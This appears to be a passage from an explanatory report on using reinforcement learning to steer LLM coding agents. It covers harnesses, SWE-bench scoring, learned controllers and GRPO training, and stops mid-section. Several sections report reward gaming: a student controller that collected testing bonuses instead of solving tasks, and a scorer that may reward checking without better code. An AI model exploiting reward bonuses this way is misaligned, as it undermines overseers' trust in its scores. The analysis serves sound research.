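# Reinforcement learning as a control layer for LLM coding agents: what it adds beyond prompting and tool use

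## What is a coding agent, and where can reinforcement learning steer it?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a code repository. It reads files, edits them and runs tests, one step at a time, until it submits a change or a limit ends the attempt. Developers use these agents to fix bugs and add features. Researchers mostly measure them on issue resolution, where the agent gets a bug report or feature request from a real project and has to produce a patch (a set of line changes) that resolves it.

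Reinforcement learning methods improve a decision-making system by letting it act and scoring the results. They suit coding agents because an agent makes many decisions per task and automated tests can check the final result. But prompts, tools and the software around the model shape the same decisions without training, so the benefit of training has to be measured against what they achieve alone.

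### One bug report, step by step

The function `kernS` in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, once crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints the bug report as an example of a clear task. The report contains little more than a title, the failing input and the error message. A coding agent given this task gets the report and the repository as it was before the fix.

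A run is one complete attempt at the task. In one possible run, the model writes a small script that calls `kernS` on the failing input, and the script crashes with the reported error. The model searches the repository for the function, opens the file and finds that the code can use the variable `kern` before setting it. It edits the function and runs the script again, which now prints an algebraic expression. It then runs the existing tests for that file, which pass, and submits.

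Real runs look much like this. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, one of the first agents for whole repositories, and examined the 286 runs in which it solved its task using GPT-4 Turbo. In every run, the agent began by either creating a file to reproduce the bug or searching for the relevant code. From the fifth step on, the most common actions were editing files and running Python.

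At each step, the model receives a prompt containing the instructions, the bug report and the history so far, and writes a short piece of reasoning and one command. Ordinary software executes the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. That software, together with the prompts, tools, memory and limits it applies, is called the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as what turns a stateless model, which keeps nothing between calls, into a working agent.

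### What prompts and tools do without learning

The harness sets many of the rules before the run begins. SWE-agent's harness shows files 100 lines at a time, returns at most 50 search results and rejects edits that would cause syntax errors. To save room in the prompt, it shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each. In the 2024 experiments, the harness ended any run that spent more than $4 on model calls and submitted whatever edits existed.

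These choices affect the results a lot. In Yang and colleagues' tests on a set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with their interface and 11.0% with a plain Linux shell. Removing a worked demonstration from the prompt lowered the plain-shell score to 7.3%. Adding a tool could also lower the score. The model solved 12.0% with a search tool that showed matches one by one and 15.7% with no search tool, apparently because it paged through every match until its budget ran out. That gap is eleven tasks, so its size is uncertain. OpenAI noted a wider spread on the same 300 tasks, where GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. None of these comparisons involved training the model for its harness.

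Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) classify these methods as "training-free" in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*. They add two more: memory that carries lessons from earlier tasks, and extra search, where the system explores several solution paths and picks one.

The agent's choice of action at a given moment remains open. Suppose the `kernS` script has just printed the right expression. The harness allows the agent to submit now, run the file's tests, or try other inputs first. A prompt can include the instruction "run the tests before submitting", but the instruction is the same whether the fix is one line or spread over ten files, and the model may ignore it. The model must still judge whether the evidence so far is good enough. A step limit ends the run after a fixed number of steps, even if the next edit would have fixed the bug, and it doesn't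 sooner stop an agent that is making no progress.

Some designers take more of these decisions away from the model. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes the range: mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a general command line, RepairAgent restricts which tools are available at each stage, and Agentless replaces the open loop with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating. A fixed sequence costs little to run and is predictable, but it applies the same steps to every task. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried Agentless on tasks that mostly need changes in several files. It handled multi-file editing poorly and scored low, and they used SWE-agent for their main results.

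An agent's decision about when to stop looks like a promising target for reinforcement learning. In the SWE-agent experiments, successful runs finished after a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones took 21 on average. This is only a correlation, since hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so it doesn't show that stopping earlier would have made any failed run succeed. It does show that many runs go on for a long time and still fail.

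### The same run as a reinforcement learning problem

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary, and the SymPy bug is enough to illustrate it.

The state is the full situation at one step, including the files, the installed packages, the edits so far, and facts the agent can't see, such as whether its patch is already correct. The agent sees only an observation, which in practice is the history of its commands and their outputs. An action is what the agent does next, such as opening a file or submitting. The policy gives the probability of each possible next action in the present situation. After the script prints the right expression, a policy might submit with probability 0.7 and run the file's tests with probability 0.3. A reward is a number that scores a step. The most common scheme for coding is an outcome reward,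 which is 0 at every step before the last. At the last step, it is 1 if the patch passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return over runs:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi_\theta$, $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces (the record of one run is its trajectory). A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

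With an outcome reward and no discount ($\gamma=1$), each run returns 1 or 0, so $J$ is the probability that a run succeeds. If a policy makes 100 attempts at the `kernS` bug and 60 of them pass, its estimated expected return on that task is 0.6. With $\gamma=0.99$, a success at step 12 returns about 0.90 and one at step 40 about 0.68, so shorter successful runs get a higher return. Without discounting, the agent loses nothing by continuing after the bug is fixed, unless it uses up the budget or damages a good patch.

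In REINFORCE, the simplest learning rule, the system makes many runs, compares each return with a baseline, and raises the probability of the actions in runs that beat the baseline while lowering it for the rest. GRPO, a dominant choice for coding agents, gets its baseline from several runs on the same task. If runs that test before submitting pass more often in a given kind of situation, testing becomes more likely there, without anyone having to specify that it is good practice. If the extra test makes no difference, training does not systematically favor it.

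### Where the learning can act

The formula does not specify what $\theta$ is, and researchers have put the learning in different parts of the system.

One option is an external controller, a separate learned component that chooses the kind of step to take while the language model stays frozen (its weights are not updated). For example, the controller might pick "check" after an edit, and the model then works out what to run. The phrase "learnable control layer" comes from *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026), which takes this approach. For the controller, the frozen model is part of the environment, like the file system. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a related design, in which a small controller learns from test feedback what to retrieve from memory and put into a frozen coding model's prompt.

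This option takes little compute and works with models whose weights are not available. However, a controller can only call for a revision, not make the model better at revising. It also doesn't reliably beat a good prompt. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) reports on controllers that learned online how to set a frozen agent's prompt, retrieval, memory, planning, checking and budget, using 120 tasks from three domains. A static prompt tuned by an automatic optimizer consistently matched or beat them. A follow-up with 5 to 12 times as much experience suggested that the controllers had too many settings to learn from too few runs. The result covers one system with a one-day training limit, so it doesn't rule out controllers, but they need to beat a tuned prompt.

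The second option is to train the model's weights on the outcomes of its runs. The model is then the policy, and learning can affect everything it writes, from the choice to open a file to the code in the patch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the harness determines both the text the model sees and the actions it can take, so training the same model through a different harness effectively gives a different policy. If the harness shortens old outputs, as SWE-agent's does, the model learns to act on shortened histories. To account for this, *OpenForgeRL* (2026) records each prompt exactly as the harness assembled it, together with the model's response.

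Learning can also change the harness. In *JoMoHa* (2026), one model, the "Engineer", proposes a harness for a task, a validation step checks the proposal, and a second model, the "Solver", attempts the task inside that harness. Both models have trainable policies. Many other systems rewrite their prompts or tools in response to results without reinforcement learning, so a harness that improves itself doesn't necessarily use it.

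In the literature, "control layer" mainly means an external controller. This report also covers training weights and harnesses, since both change what an agent does next.

A monitor watches a run and predicts whether it will fail, so that the harness can stop it early. Developers can build one by supervised learning: they collect finished runs, label each as passed or failed, and fit a model to predict the label. This isn't reinforcement learning, because it doesn't search for actions with a higher return. Monitors are still a useful comparison, because one that stops bad runs as well as a trained policy does would leave less reason to train the policy for that purpose.

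### How benchmarks score a run

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench and benchmarks derived from it. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and required at least one to go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

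The agent never sees the tests that decide its score. After the agent submits a patch, the evaluation software applies it and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with a correct fix; for the SymPy bug, it asserts that `kernS` returns `2*x/(x-1)` for the reported input. The second group already passes on the old code and catches patches that break something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The resolution rate is the share of tasks resolved, and pass@1 is that rate when the agent gets one attempt per task. Systems that make several attempts and keep the best one will score higher, so their figures are not comparable with pass@1.

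In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A retrieval program selected some files and the model wrote a patch in one go, with no agent loop. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% with that method and 12.47% inside SWE-agent in 2024. The model was the same, so this large gain came from interaction and tools.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 Python repositories | The original set |
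| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 11 of those repositories | Self-contained bug fixes, cheaper to run |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Subset of the original | Developers screened issue texts and tests |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 repositories | Nine programming languages |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 repositories | Longer tasks; 731 public, the rest private |

For Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the original tasks and dropped any in which one of three reviewers found a serious fault. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains that Multilingual addresses the original's restriction to Python. Pro is meant to be harder. Its human fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, whereas Deng and colleagues count 161 Verified tasks that need only one or two changed lines. Pro also gives the agent written requirements and, where relevant, the function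 names that the tests expect, so success depends less on guessing what the reporter meant.

The leading models' scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% on Pro and 95.5% on Verified. OpenAI has given up on both benchmarks. Its reasons were faulty tests and leaked solutions in Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026) and an estimate that 30% of Pro's tasks are broken (*Separating signal from noise*).

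Comparing two versions of one agent on the same tasks is still informative, within limits. If an agent resolves half of its tasks, the selection of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points on 300 tasks and 2.2 on 500, so a small gain on a single benchmark is weak evidence. Differences in harness can change scores by more than that. In November 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* (2026) listed a highest developer-reported Pro score of 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, and a highest score of 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, in the uniform harness run by Scale AI, the company behind Pro. The models differ, so the harness can't account for the whole gap, and its share can't be calculated from these two figures alone.

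## How does a learned controller choose the steps of an unchanged model?

Yi and Song (2026), in *Learning to Control LLM Agent Harnesses with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, model running a harness as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a problem with states, actions and rewards. They call this the Harness MDP. Their external controller is a small neural network that learns from records of finished runs which kinds of step tend to go with high scores.

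### What the controller sees and chooses

Before each step, the harness reduces the run so far to a short list of numbers. They cover how far the run has got, whether a draft exists, how much of the scoring rubric the draft covers, the error count, the remaining budget, recent test results and the previous action. The controller receives only these numbers, not the bug report or the code, so it treats two very different bugs the same way if their numbers match. To use the rubric feature on a new bug, a developer would first have to write the rubric.

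The network uses this list to compute a probability for each of seven actions: OBSERVE, RETRIEVE, CALL-TOOL, DRAFT, CHECK, REVISE and SUBMIT. In a bug fix, these roughly correspond to looking at the situation, finding relevant code, running a command, writing a patch, checking it, changing it and submitting it. The harness blocks any action that is invalid at that point. The frozen model still writes the content of each step.

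The controller gets no reward until the run ends. A scorer then grades the result against a list of criteria, adds up the points and divides by the maximum, which gives a score between 0 and 1. This allows partial credit, unlike the pass-or-fail reward in SWE-bench.

### Learning from finished runs

Trying out untrained controllers on live tasks is expensive, and many of the resulting runs are useless. Yi and Song therefore trained offline. They collected runs from a basic harness and from exploratory variants of it, then fitted the controller to these records without making new runs. Their method, advantage-weighted regression, is imitation in which better runs count for more. It minimizes

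$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,w\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big],\qquad w=\exp(A/\beta)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded steps, each with a state $s$ and the action $a$ that followed. The advantage $A$ is how far the run scored above or below average. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the method favors good runs. If every weight $w$ equals 1, the formula becomes plain imitation (behavior cloning).

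Take three runs that scored 1, 0.5 and 0, so that the average is 0.5, and set $\beta$ to 0.5:

| Score | Advantage $A$ | Weight $\exp(A/0.5)$ | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 2.72 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 24% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 9% |

Suppose all three runs reached the same state, with a finished but unchecked draft. The run that scored 1 chose CHECK and the others chose SUBMIT. Plain imitation would teach the controller to choose CHECK a third of the time, while weighted imitation would raise that to two thirds. Yi and Song used a smaller $\beta$ of 0.2 and kept all weights between 0.1 and 10, which would give the three runs weights of 10, 1 and 0.1. The best run would then have 90% of the total weight.

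Even the run that scored 0 has a positive weight, so the method still copies bad runs, but less than good ones. It never directly lowers an action's probability, unlike REINFORCE, which does so after a bad run.

The weights also don't distinguish actions that caused a high score from actions that merely accompanied one. If the exploratory harnesses happened to check more often on easy tasks, the controller would learn to check more, even if checking didn't help. Computing the advantage among runs on the same task would remove this particular bias.

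### Why a bonus for checking can backfire

Directly rewarding a controller for checking is risky, even if checking is good practice. In a one-step example from Yi and Song, SUBMIT leads to a good result worth 1 and CHECK leads to a bad result worth 0, so the best policy submits. If CHECK earns a bonus of more than 1, the best policy under the new reward checks every time and produces the bad result.

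That example is artificial, but small bonuses can have the same effect if the controller can collect them repeatedly. At 0.05 per check, the controller earns more from 21 checks than from solving a task.

There is a safe way to give intermediate rewards, which goes back to a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer assigns each state a value $\Phi$, called a potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

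$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\Phi_t(s_t)$$

The potential has to be zero when the run ends. Suppose the state "this draft has passed a check" has a potential of 0.3 and the starting state has a potential of zero. The controller gains 0.3 when the draft passes and loses 0.3 when it breaks the draft or the run ends. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy stays the same. Yi and Song's main experiments use no intermediate rewards of either kind.

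A project for a 2026 Stanford course on reinforcement learning shows the problem with bonuses in practice. Two students trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to repair short Python programs using a frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The controller chose among eight actions, including editing, writing a test, running tests and stopping. The students trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which lets the controller act, scores the results and changes its policy a little at a time.

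In one version, the controller earned 1 point for stopping with all visible tests passing, plus small bonuses for intermediate steps, such as 0.02 for testing after an edit and 0.05 for adding a valid test. All five training runs ended with a controller that solved none of the 29 test problems. Running tests made up 31% of its actions, against 8% for a controller trained with a cost penalty instead of bonuses, and stopping fell from 19% to 4%. Four of the five had learned a working policy early in training, solving roughly 80% to 90% of a smaller test sample, but then lost it. Limiting the testing bonus to the first test after each edit didn't prevent this. This is one set of bonuses in one small student experiment, so it doesn't show that every such scheme fails.

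### What the records can't teach

However strongly offline training favors the best runs, the weighted average score of the recorded runs can't exceed the highest score among them. In the three-run example, weighting raises the average from 0.5 to 0.79, but no choice of $\beta$ can raise it above 1, the best run's score.

If a group of bugs needs two rounds of testing and revision, but every recorded run submitted after one, the records contain no evidence that a second round is worthwhile and no successful example to copy. A trained network picks one action at a time, so it could still happen to take a second round by combining steps from different runs. But training makes no new runs, so it couldn't test whether this worked.

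Recorded runs that score well above average don't guarantee that the trained controller will improve either. In Yi and Song's planning tasks, the best recorded score was 0.552 above the average, but the trained controller improved on the basic harness by only 0.026. The good runs may have depended on what the frozen model happened to write, which the controller can't reproduce by choosing the same actions.

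Online training, where the controller learns from its own new runs, removes the limit but needs a lot of experience. The Stanford students also trained a version with only the end-of-run reward, and its choices were still close to random after about 4,000 steps.

### Did the controller improve the results?

Yi and Song tested the method in six domains with 100 tasks each, using 80 tasks per domain to collect runs and holding out 20 for evaluation. They repeated training three times and ran each held-out task three times per repeat, which gave 180 evaluation episodes per domain. These episodes cover only 20 tasks, so they are not 180 independent measurements. The paper doesn't name the frozen model, which makes its results hard to compare with others.

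Yi and Song's coding tasks don't include repository issues like those in SWE-bench, so their result is indirect evidence about coding agents that work on whole repositories. They left out SWE-bench Lite and two other benchmarks because the native evaluation interfaces were unavailable or their harness couldn't represent the tasks faithfully.

They compared the trained controller with plain imitation of the same records and with "forced checking", which inserts checks mechanically. The changes below show how many percentage points each method's final score differs from that of its own run of the basic harness.

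| Domain | Score, basic → trained | Trained controller | Imitation | Forced checking | Trained runs with a check before submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.712 → 0.812 | +10.0 | −8.3 | 0.0 | 17.8% |
| Planning | 0.385 → 0.412 | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 6.7% |
| Knowledge work | 0.450 → 0.464 | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 5.6% |
| Research | 0.314 → 0.311 | −0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 | 13.9% |
| Long memory | 0.453 → 0.451 | −0.3 | −5.8 | 0.0 | 10.0% |
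| Multiple tools | 0.528 → 0.515 | −1.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 | 8.9% |

The average gain is 2.0 points, but it falls to about 0.4 without coding, and none of the other five changes is clearly different from zero. Yi and Song found gains of 18.2 points on customer-service tasks and 13.2 points on database tasks, both adapted from public benchmarks. They scored both with their own rubrics, so these aren't official benchmark results.

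The comparison with imitation shows that giving better runs more weight matters. In coding, copying all recorded runs equally left the agent 8.3 points below the basic harness, probably because the exploratory runs included many poor ones. With more weight on the better runs, the agent scored 10.0 points above the harness.

The clearest change in behavior was that the trained controller checked more often before submitting. Across the six domains, the basic harness did so in 1 of 1,080 runs and the trained controller in 113. In coding, the rate rose from 0% to 17.8%.

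Early submission got worse in research tasks, rising from 0% to 25% of runs (45 of 180). The size of the increase depends on the detector's threshold, and a looser one labels every research run of the basic harness as early. But early submissions also rose in the adapted database tasks, from 8.3% to 27.8%. More checking and stopping too soon can evidently occur together, and Yi and Song conclude that a controller needs a separate objective for each.

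### Did the coding gain come from better code?

The coding gain depends on the scorer. Yi and Song first used a strict scorer designed for the coding tasks, which gave the basic harness 0.929 out of 1. Training lowered that score by about 0.006. When they switched to the structural scorer they used in the other domains, the basic harness's score dropped to 0.712, though its behavior hadn't changed, and training then produced the 10-point gain.

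A score of 0.929 leaves little room to improve, which was a reason to switch scorers. However, Yi and Song list the new scorer's criteria as parseable output, safety limits, cost limits, testing and checking, so an agent can raise its score by testing and checking more, even if its code is no better. They also describe using the same scorer for training and evaluation. If that holds for the new coding scorer, the reward includes an indirect bonus for checking, the kind of reward their own theory warns against.

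Forcing checks into runs didn't change the score, which suggests that the scorer doesn't simply give points for any check. The size of the gain is also hard to explain by checking alone. Checks appeared in an extra 17.8% of runs, so each of those runs would have had to gain 0.56 to produce an average gain of 0.10 across all runs. Testing before submission also rose, from 76.7% to 86.7% of runs. Even if the extra tests and extra checks were all in different runs, each of those runs would have needed to gain 0.36.

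So the controller probably did more than collect points for checking. It may have checked at more useful moments than the forced rule did, or improved on other criteria such as cost. Yi and Song don't break the gain down by criterion, so we can't tell. The results also don't show that more programs worked. Harder coding tasks, scored only by tests the agent can't see, would give a much clearer answer.

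### Controllers that change what the model reads

A controller can also change the model's prompt while keeping the order of steps fixed. In *PYTHALAB-MERA*, the controller chooses what to add to the prompt from memory before each attempt. Its eight options include adding nothing, adding an earlier attempt that failed in a similar way, adding an earlier program with a similar structure, and adding a function from a program that passed. The model then writes a complete Python file, which a series of automatic checks accepts or rejects.

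The controller is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the reward of each option in the present situation without planning ahead. It uses a rule called LinUCB, which gives each option $a$ the score

$$U(a)=\hat\theta_a^{\top}\phi+\alpha\sqrt{\phi^{\top}A_a^{-1}\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of 16 numbers describing the situation, including the type of the last failure and the number of attempts so far. The first term is the predicted reward, with weights $\hat\theta_a$ learned from earlier attempts. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by $\alpha$. The matrix $A_a$ records the situations in which the controller has tried the option, so the bonus shrinks as the controller gains experience with it. The controller picks the option with the highest total. After a run, it also credits earlier choices with part of the later rewards.

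The test used a frozen 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop. On three hard tasks, each run three times, *PYTHALAB-MERA* passed 8 of 9 runs and a baseline that revised its own code passed none. On a broader set of 11 tasks, each run once, *PYTHALAB-MERA* passed all 11 and the baseline passed 10.

The learned choice probably doesn't explain the gap on the hard tasks. The nine runs took 14 attempts in total, which is very little data for choosing among eight options. On one of the tasks, all three runs passed at the first attempt, before the controller had any feedback from that run, so the advantage there must have come from the prompt, material saved earlier, or luck. The memory stores successful programs, so repeats of a task could also benefit from earlier solutions if the memory isn't cleared between runs. The paper doesn't test a fixed or random choice of option with the same memory,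 which would isolate the effect of learning.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, give the controller more freedom by letting it write advice. Every five steps, their advisor, a small language model, reads what the frozen agent has done and adds a message to the agent's prompt. They trained the advisor with GRPO, rewarding both correct patches and short runs. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash in mini-SWE-agent, and the test set was 49 issues from one repository.

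| Setup | Issues resolved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 61.2% | 19.1 |
| Agent with a prompt to be efficient | No clear change | No clear change |
| Agent with untrained advisor | 52.6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with trained advisor | 61.2% | 14.4 |

This comparison separates the effects of prompting and training better than the others in this section. A fixed instruction to be efficient had no measurable effect. An untrained advisor already produced the full reduction in steps, but the agent solved fewer issues. Training the advisor restored the solve rate and kept most of the reduction in steps. With 49 issues, the standard error of a single pass over the test set is about 7 points, so the 8.6-point recovery in solve rate is promising but uncertain.

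The trained advisor also worked with Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model it had never advised. It cut the model's steps by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, without reducing the number of issues resolved. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for this model, but that matches the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An advisor can be trained without reinforcement learning. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critic models on example critiques, then trains one of them, a 4-billion-parameter model, further on pairs of better and worse critiques. The critics raised the resolution rates of six unchanged agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. These are large gains on hidden tests, though the agents started at only 3.0% to 21.6%. The training tasks came from the same repositories as the test tasks, so the critics may have learned things about those projects that wouldn't help elsewhere. Even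 so, an advisor trained with reinforcement learning should have to beat both this kind of critic and a fixed prompt.

### When does a simple rule do as well?

In the Stanford project, calling the model once and accepting its answer solved about 79% of the 29 problems. The best learned controller solved about 78% and used 3.4 model calls per problem. A controller that picked actions at random solved 48%, so training helped, but not enough to beat a single call. The problems were short programming exercises, most of which the frozen model could solve on its first attempt. A controller is more useful when first attempts often fail and feedback helps the model repair them.

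Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, approach the same choice without reinforcement learning. Their controller keeps a belief $b$, the probability that the current patch is correct. It can run a cheap but unreliable check, ask the frozen model for another patch, pay for a full verification, or stop. If a cheap check passes, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

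$$b'=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})\,b}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})\,b+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})\,(1-b)}$$

If the model revises the patch, the belief $b$ that the patch is correct becomes $b(1-p_{\text{break}})+(1-b)\,p_{\text{fix}}$, where $p_{\text{break}}$ is the chance of breaking a correct patch and $p_{\text{fix}}$ the chance of repairing a wrong one. All these probabilities come from counting what happened to earlier patches. The controller then calculates which action has the highest expected value after penalties. If a correct patch earns a reward $R$ and verification carries a penalty $C$, verifying now is worth $bR-C$.

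Suppose the controller's belief that a patch is correct is 0.4, a correct patch earns a reward of 100, and verification carries a penalty of 50. Verifying immediately has an expected value of $0.4\times100-50=-10$, so stopping, which has a value of 0, is better. A

 public test is also available, with a penalty of 5, that passes 80% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. The test passes half the time, and a pass raises the belief to 0.64, which gives verification an expected value of 14. If the test fails, the controller stops. Testing first therefore has an expected value of $0.5\times14-5=2$, the highest of the three options, and the controller can calculate this without any trial-and-error training.

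Papamarkou and colleagues tested two such controllers and eight simpler rules with six models on nine benchmarks, varying the costs and rewards. When verification cost less than about a tenth of the reward, the best rule was usually to verify every patch. When it cost between a tenth of the reward and the full reward, a simple gate that ran the public tests and verified only the patches that passed often did as well as the Bayesian controllers or slightly better. The gate worked best where the public tests predicted the hidden ones well. Planning several steps ahead beat looking one step ahead only where the model repaired at least about 15% of its wrong patches.

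The Bayesian controllers did best when the verification cost $C$ was close to or above the reward $R$, but a controller can win under those conditions simply by giving up often. If $C$ is at least as large as $R$, then $bR-C$ can never be positive, so the best policy is to stop at once with a value of 0. None of the eight simpler rules did that. On SWE-bench Lite, the cost was 90 and the reward 100, so verifying a patch was worthwhile only when the belief $b$ was above 0.9. Only 21.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's first patches there were correct, so verifying all of them would lose a lot of value. The Bayesian controllers had the highest value in that test, but this doesn't show that they solved more issues. The experiment also replayed patches generated in advance, up to three per task, so it didn't test the controllers on live runs.

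A controller that decides when to verify a patch is more useful when verification is expensive. Running a ten-minute test suite usually costs little compared with the value of fixing a bug, so there is little reason to train or compute a policy for deciding when to run it. But having an experienced developer read the patch can easily cost more than a minor fix is worth.

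## How does reinforcement learning train the model to choose its own steps?

When training updates the model's own weights, it makes individual tokens (words or parts of words) more or less likely. The model writes each action as a sequence of these tokens, whereas an external controller chooses from a short list of step types.

### One training iteration

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, describe a typical training loop. They used it on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and about 4,500 tasks. One iteration goes like this:

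1. The system picks 64 tasks and starts eight runs on each, 512 in total. Each run gets its own isolated copy of the repository, so the runs can't interfere with each other.
2. The model works on each task through its tools, for at most 50 steps or about 32,000 tokens. The system records every token.
3. Ordinary software runs the task's tests on the final code and gives the run a reward of 1 or 0.
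4. The system compares the eight runs on each task and computes an advantage for each run.
5. It updates the model's weights, and the next iteration starts with the updated model.

Cao and colleagues used the model from step 125 of this process, which took about 4,600 GPU hours. Much of the difficulty is practical, because setting up repositories and running tests occupies CPUs while the more expensive GPUs sit idle. Overlapping these stages across runs made the process 1.55 times as fast.

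The eight runs on a task differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. One run might reproduce the bug first, while another edits the code straight away. Comparing runs on the same task removes the effect of the task's difficulty. The runs should also use the same harness, or the comparison would partly measure which harness made the task easier.

### From test results to advantages

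*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems. For a group of $G$ runs with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of run $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the `kernS` bug and two succeed. The mean $\mu$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.433. Each successful run gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$, and each failed run gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. (This divides by the group size inside the square root, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

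| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight runs fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the runs. This wastes a lot of computation on hard tasks. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. In the baseline training setup in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only about 26 to 31 of the 64 groups in a batch contained both successes and failures.

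Many teams leave out the division by $\sigma$. Cao and colleagues instead compare each run with the average of the other seven, which gives +0.86 for each success and −0.29 for each failure in the example. Each success still counts three times as much as each failure, but groups in which nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail no longer get extra weight from their small standard deviation.

### From advantages to new weights

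GRPO then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in run $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability of token $t$, given everything before it, divided by the token's probability when the model made the run. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. Cao and colleagues leave this penalty out.

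The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the token is from a successful run, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.6, and if it is from a failed run, lowering its probability helps only down to 0.4. Clipping matters when the system makes several updates from the same runs, because at the first update the new and old probabilities are the same and every ratio is 1.

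Dividing by $|o_i|$ gives each run the same total weight, so a token in a long failed run gets a smaller penalty than one in a short failed run. This is a problem for agents that already tend to run too long, and Cao and colleagues drop this division too.

### Only the model's own tokens count

A run's record contains both the model's text and the output of its commands. When the `kernS` script crashes, for example, the record includes an error message that the model didn't write. If the update included that message, a successful run would make the model more likely to write error messages itself.

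The training software multiplies each token's term in the objective by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if it came from the instructions or a tool. A tool's error message still affects the probability of everything the model writes next, so the model can learn to open the right file after a certain error without learning to generate the message itself.

Training can penalize individual messages within a run. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to −5 for any message with an invalid tool call or badly formed reasoning, even if the run succeeds. When the researchers removed this penalty from one version of their method, the success rate during training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% in three steps, so scoring only the outcome evidently wasn't enough to keep that version stable.

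### One score for a hundred steps

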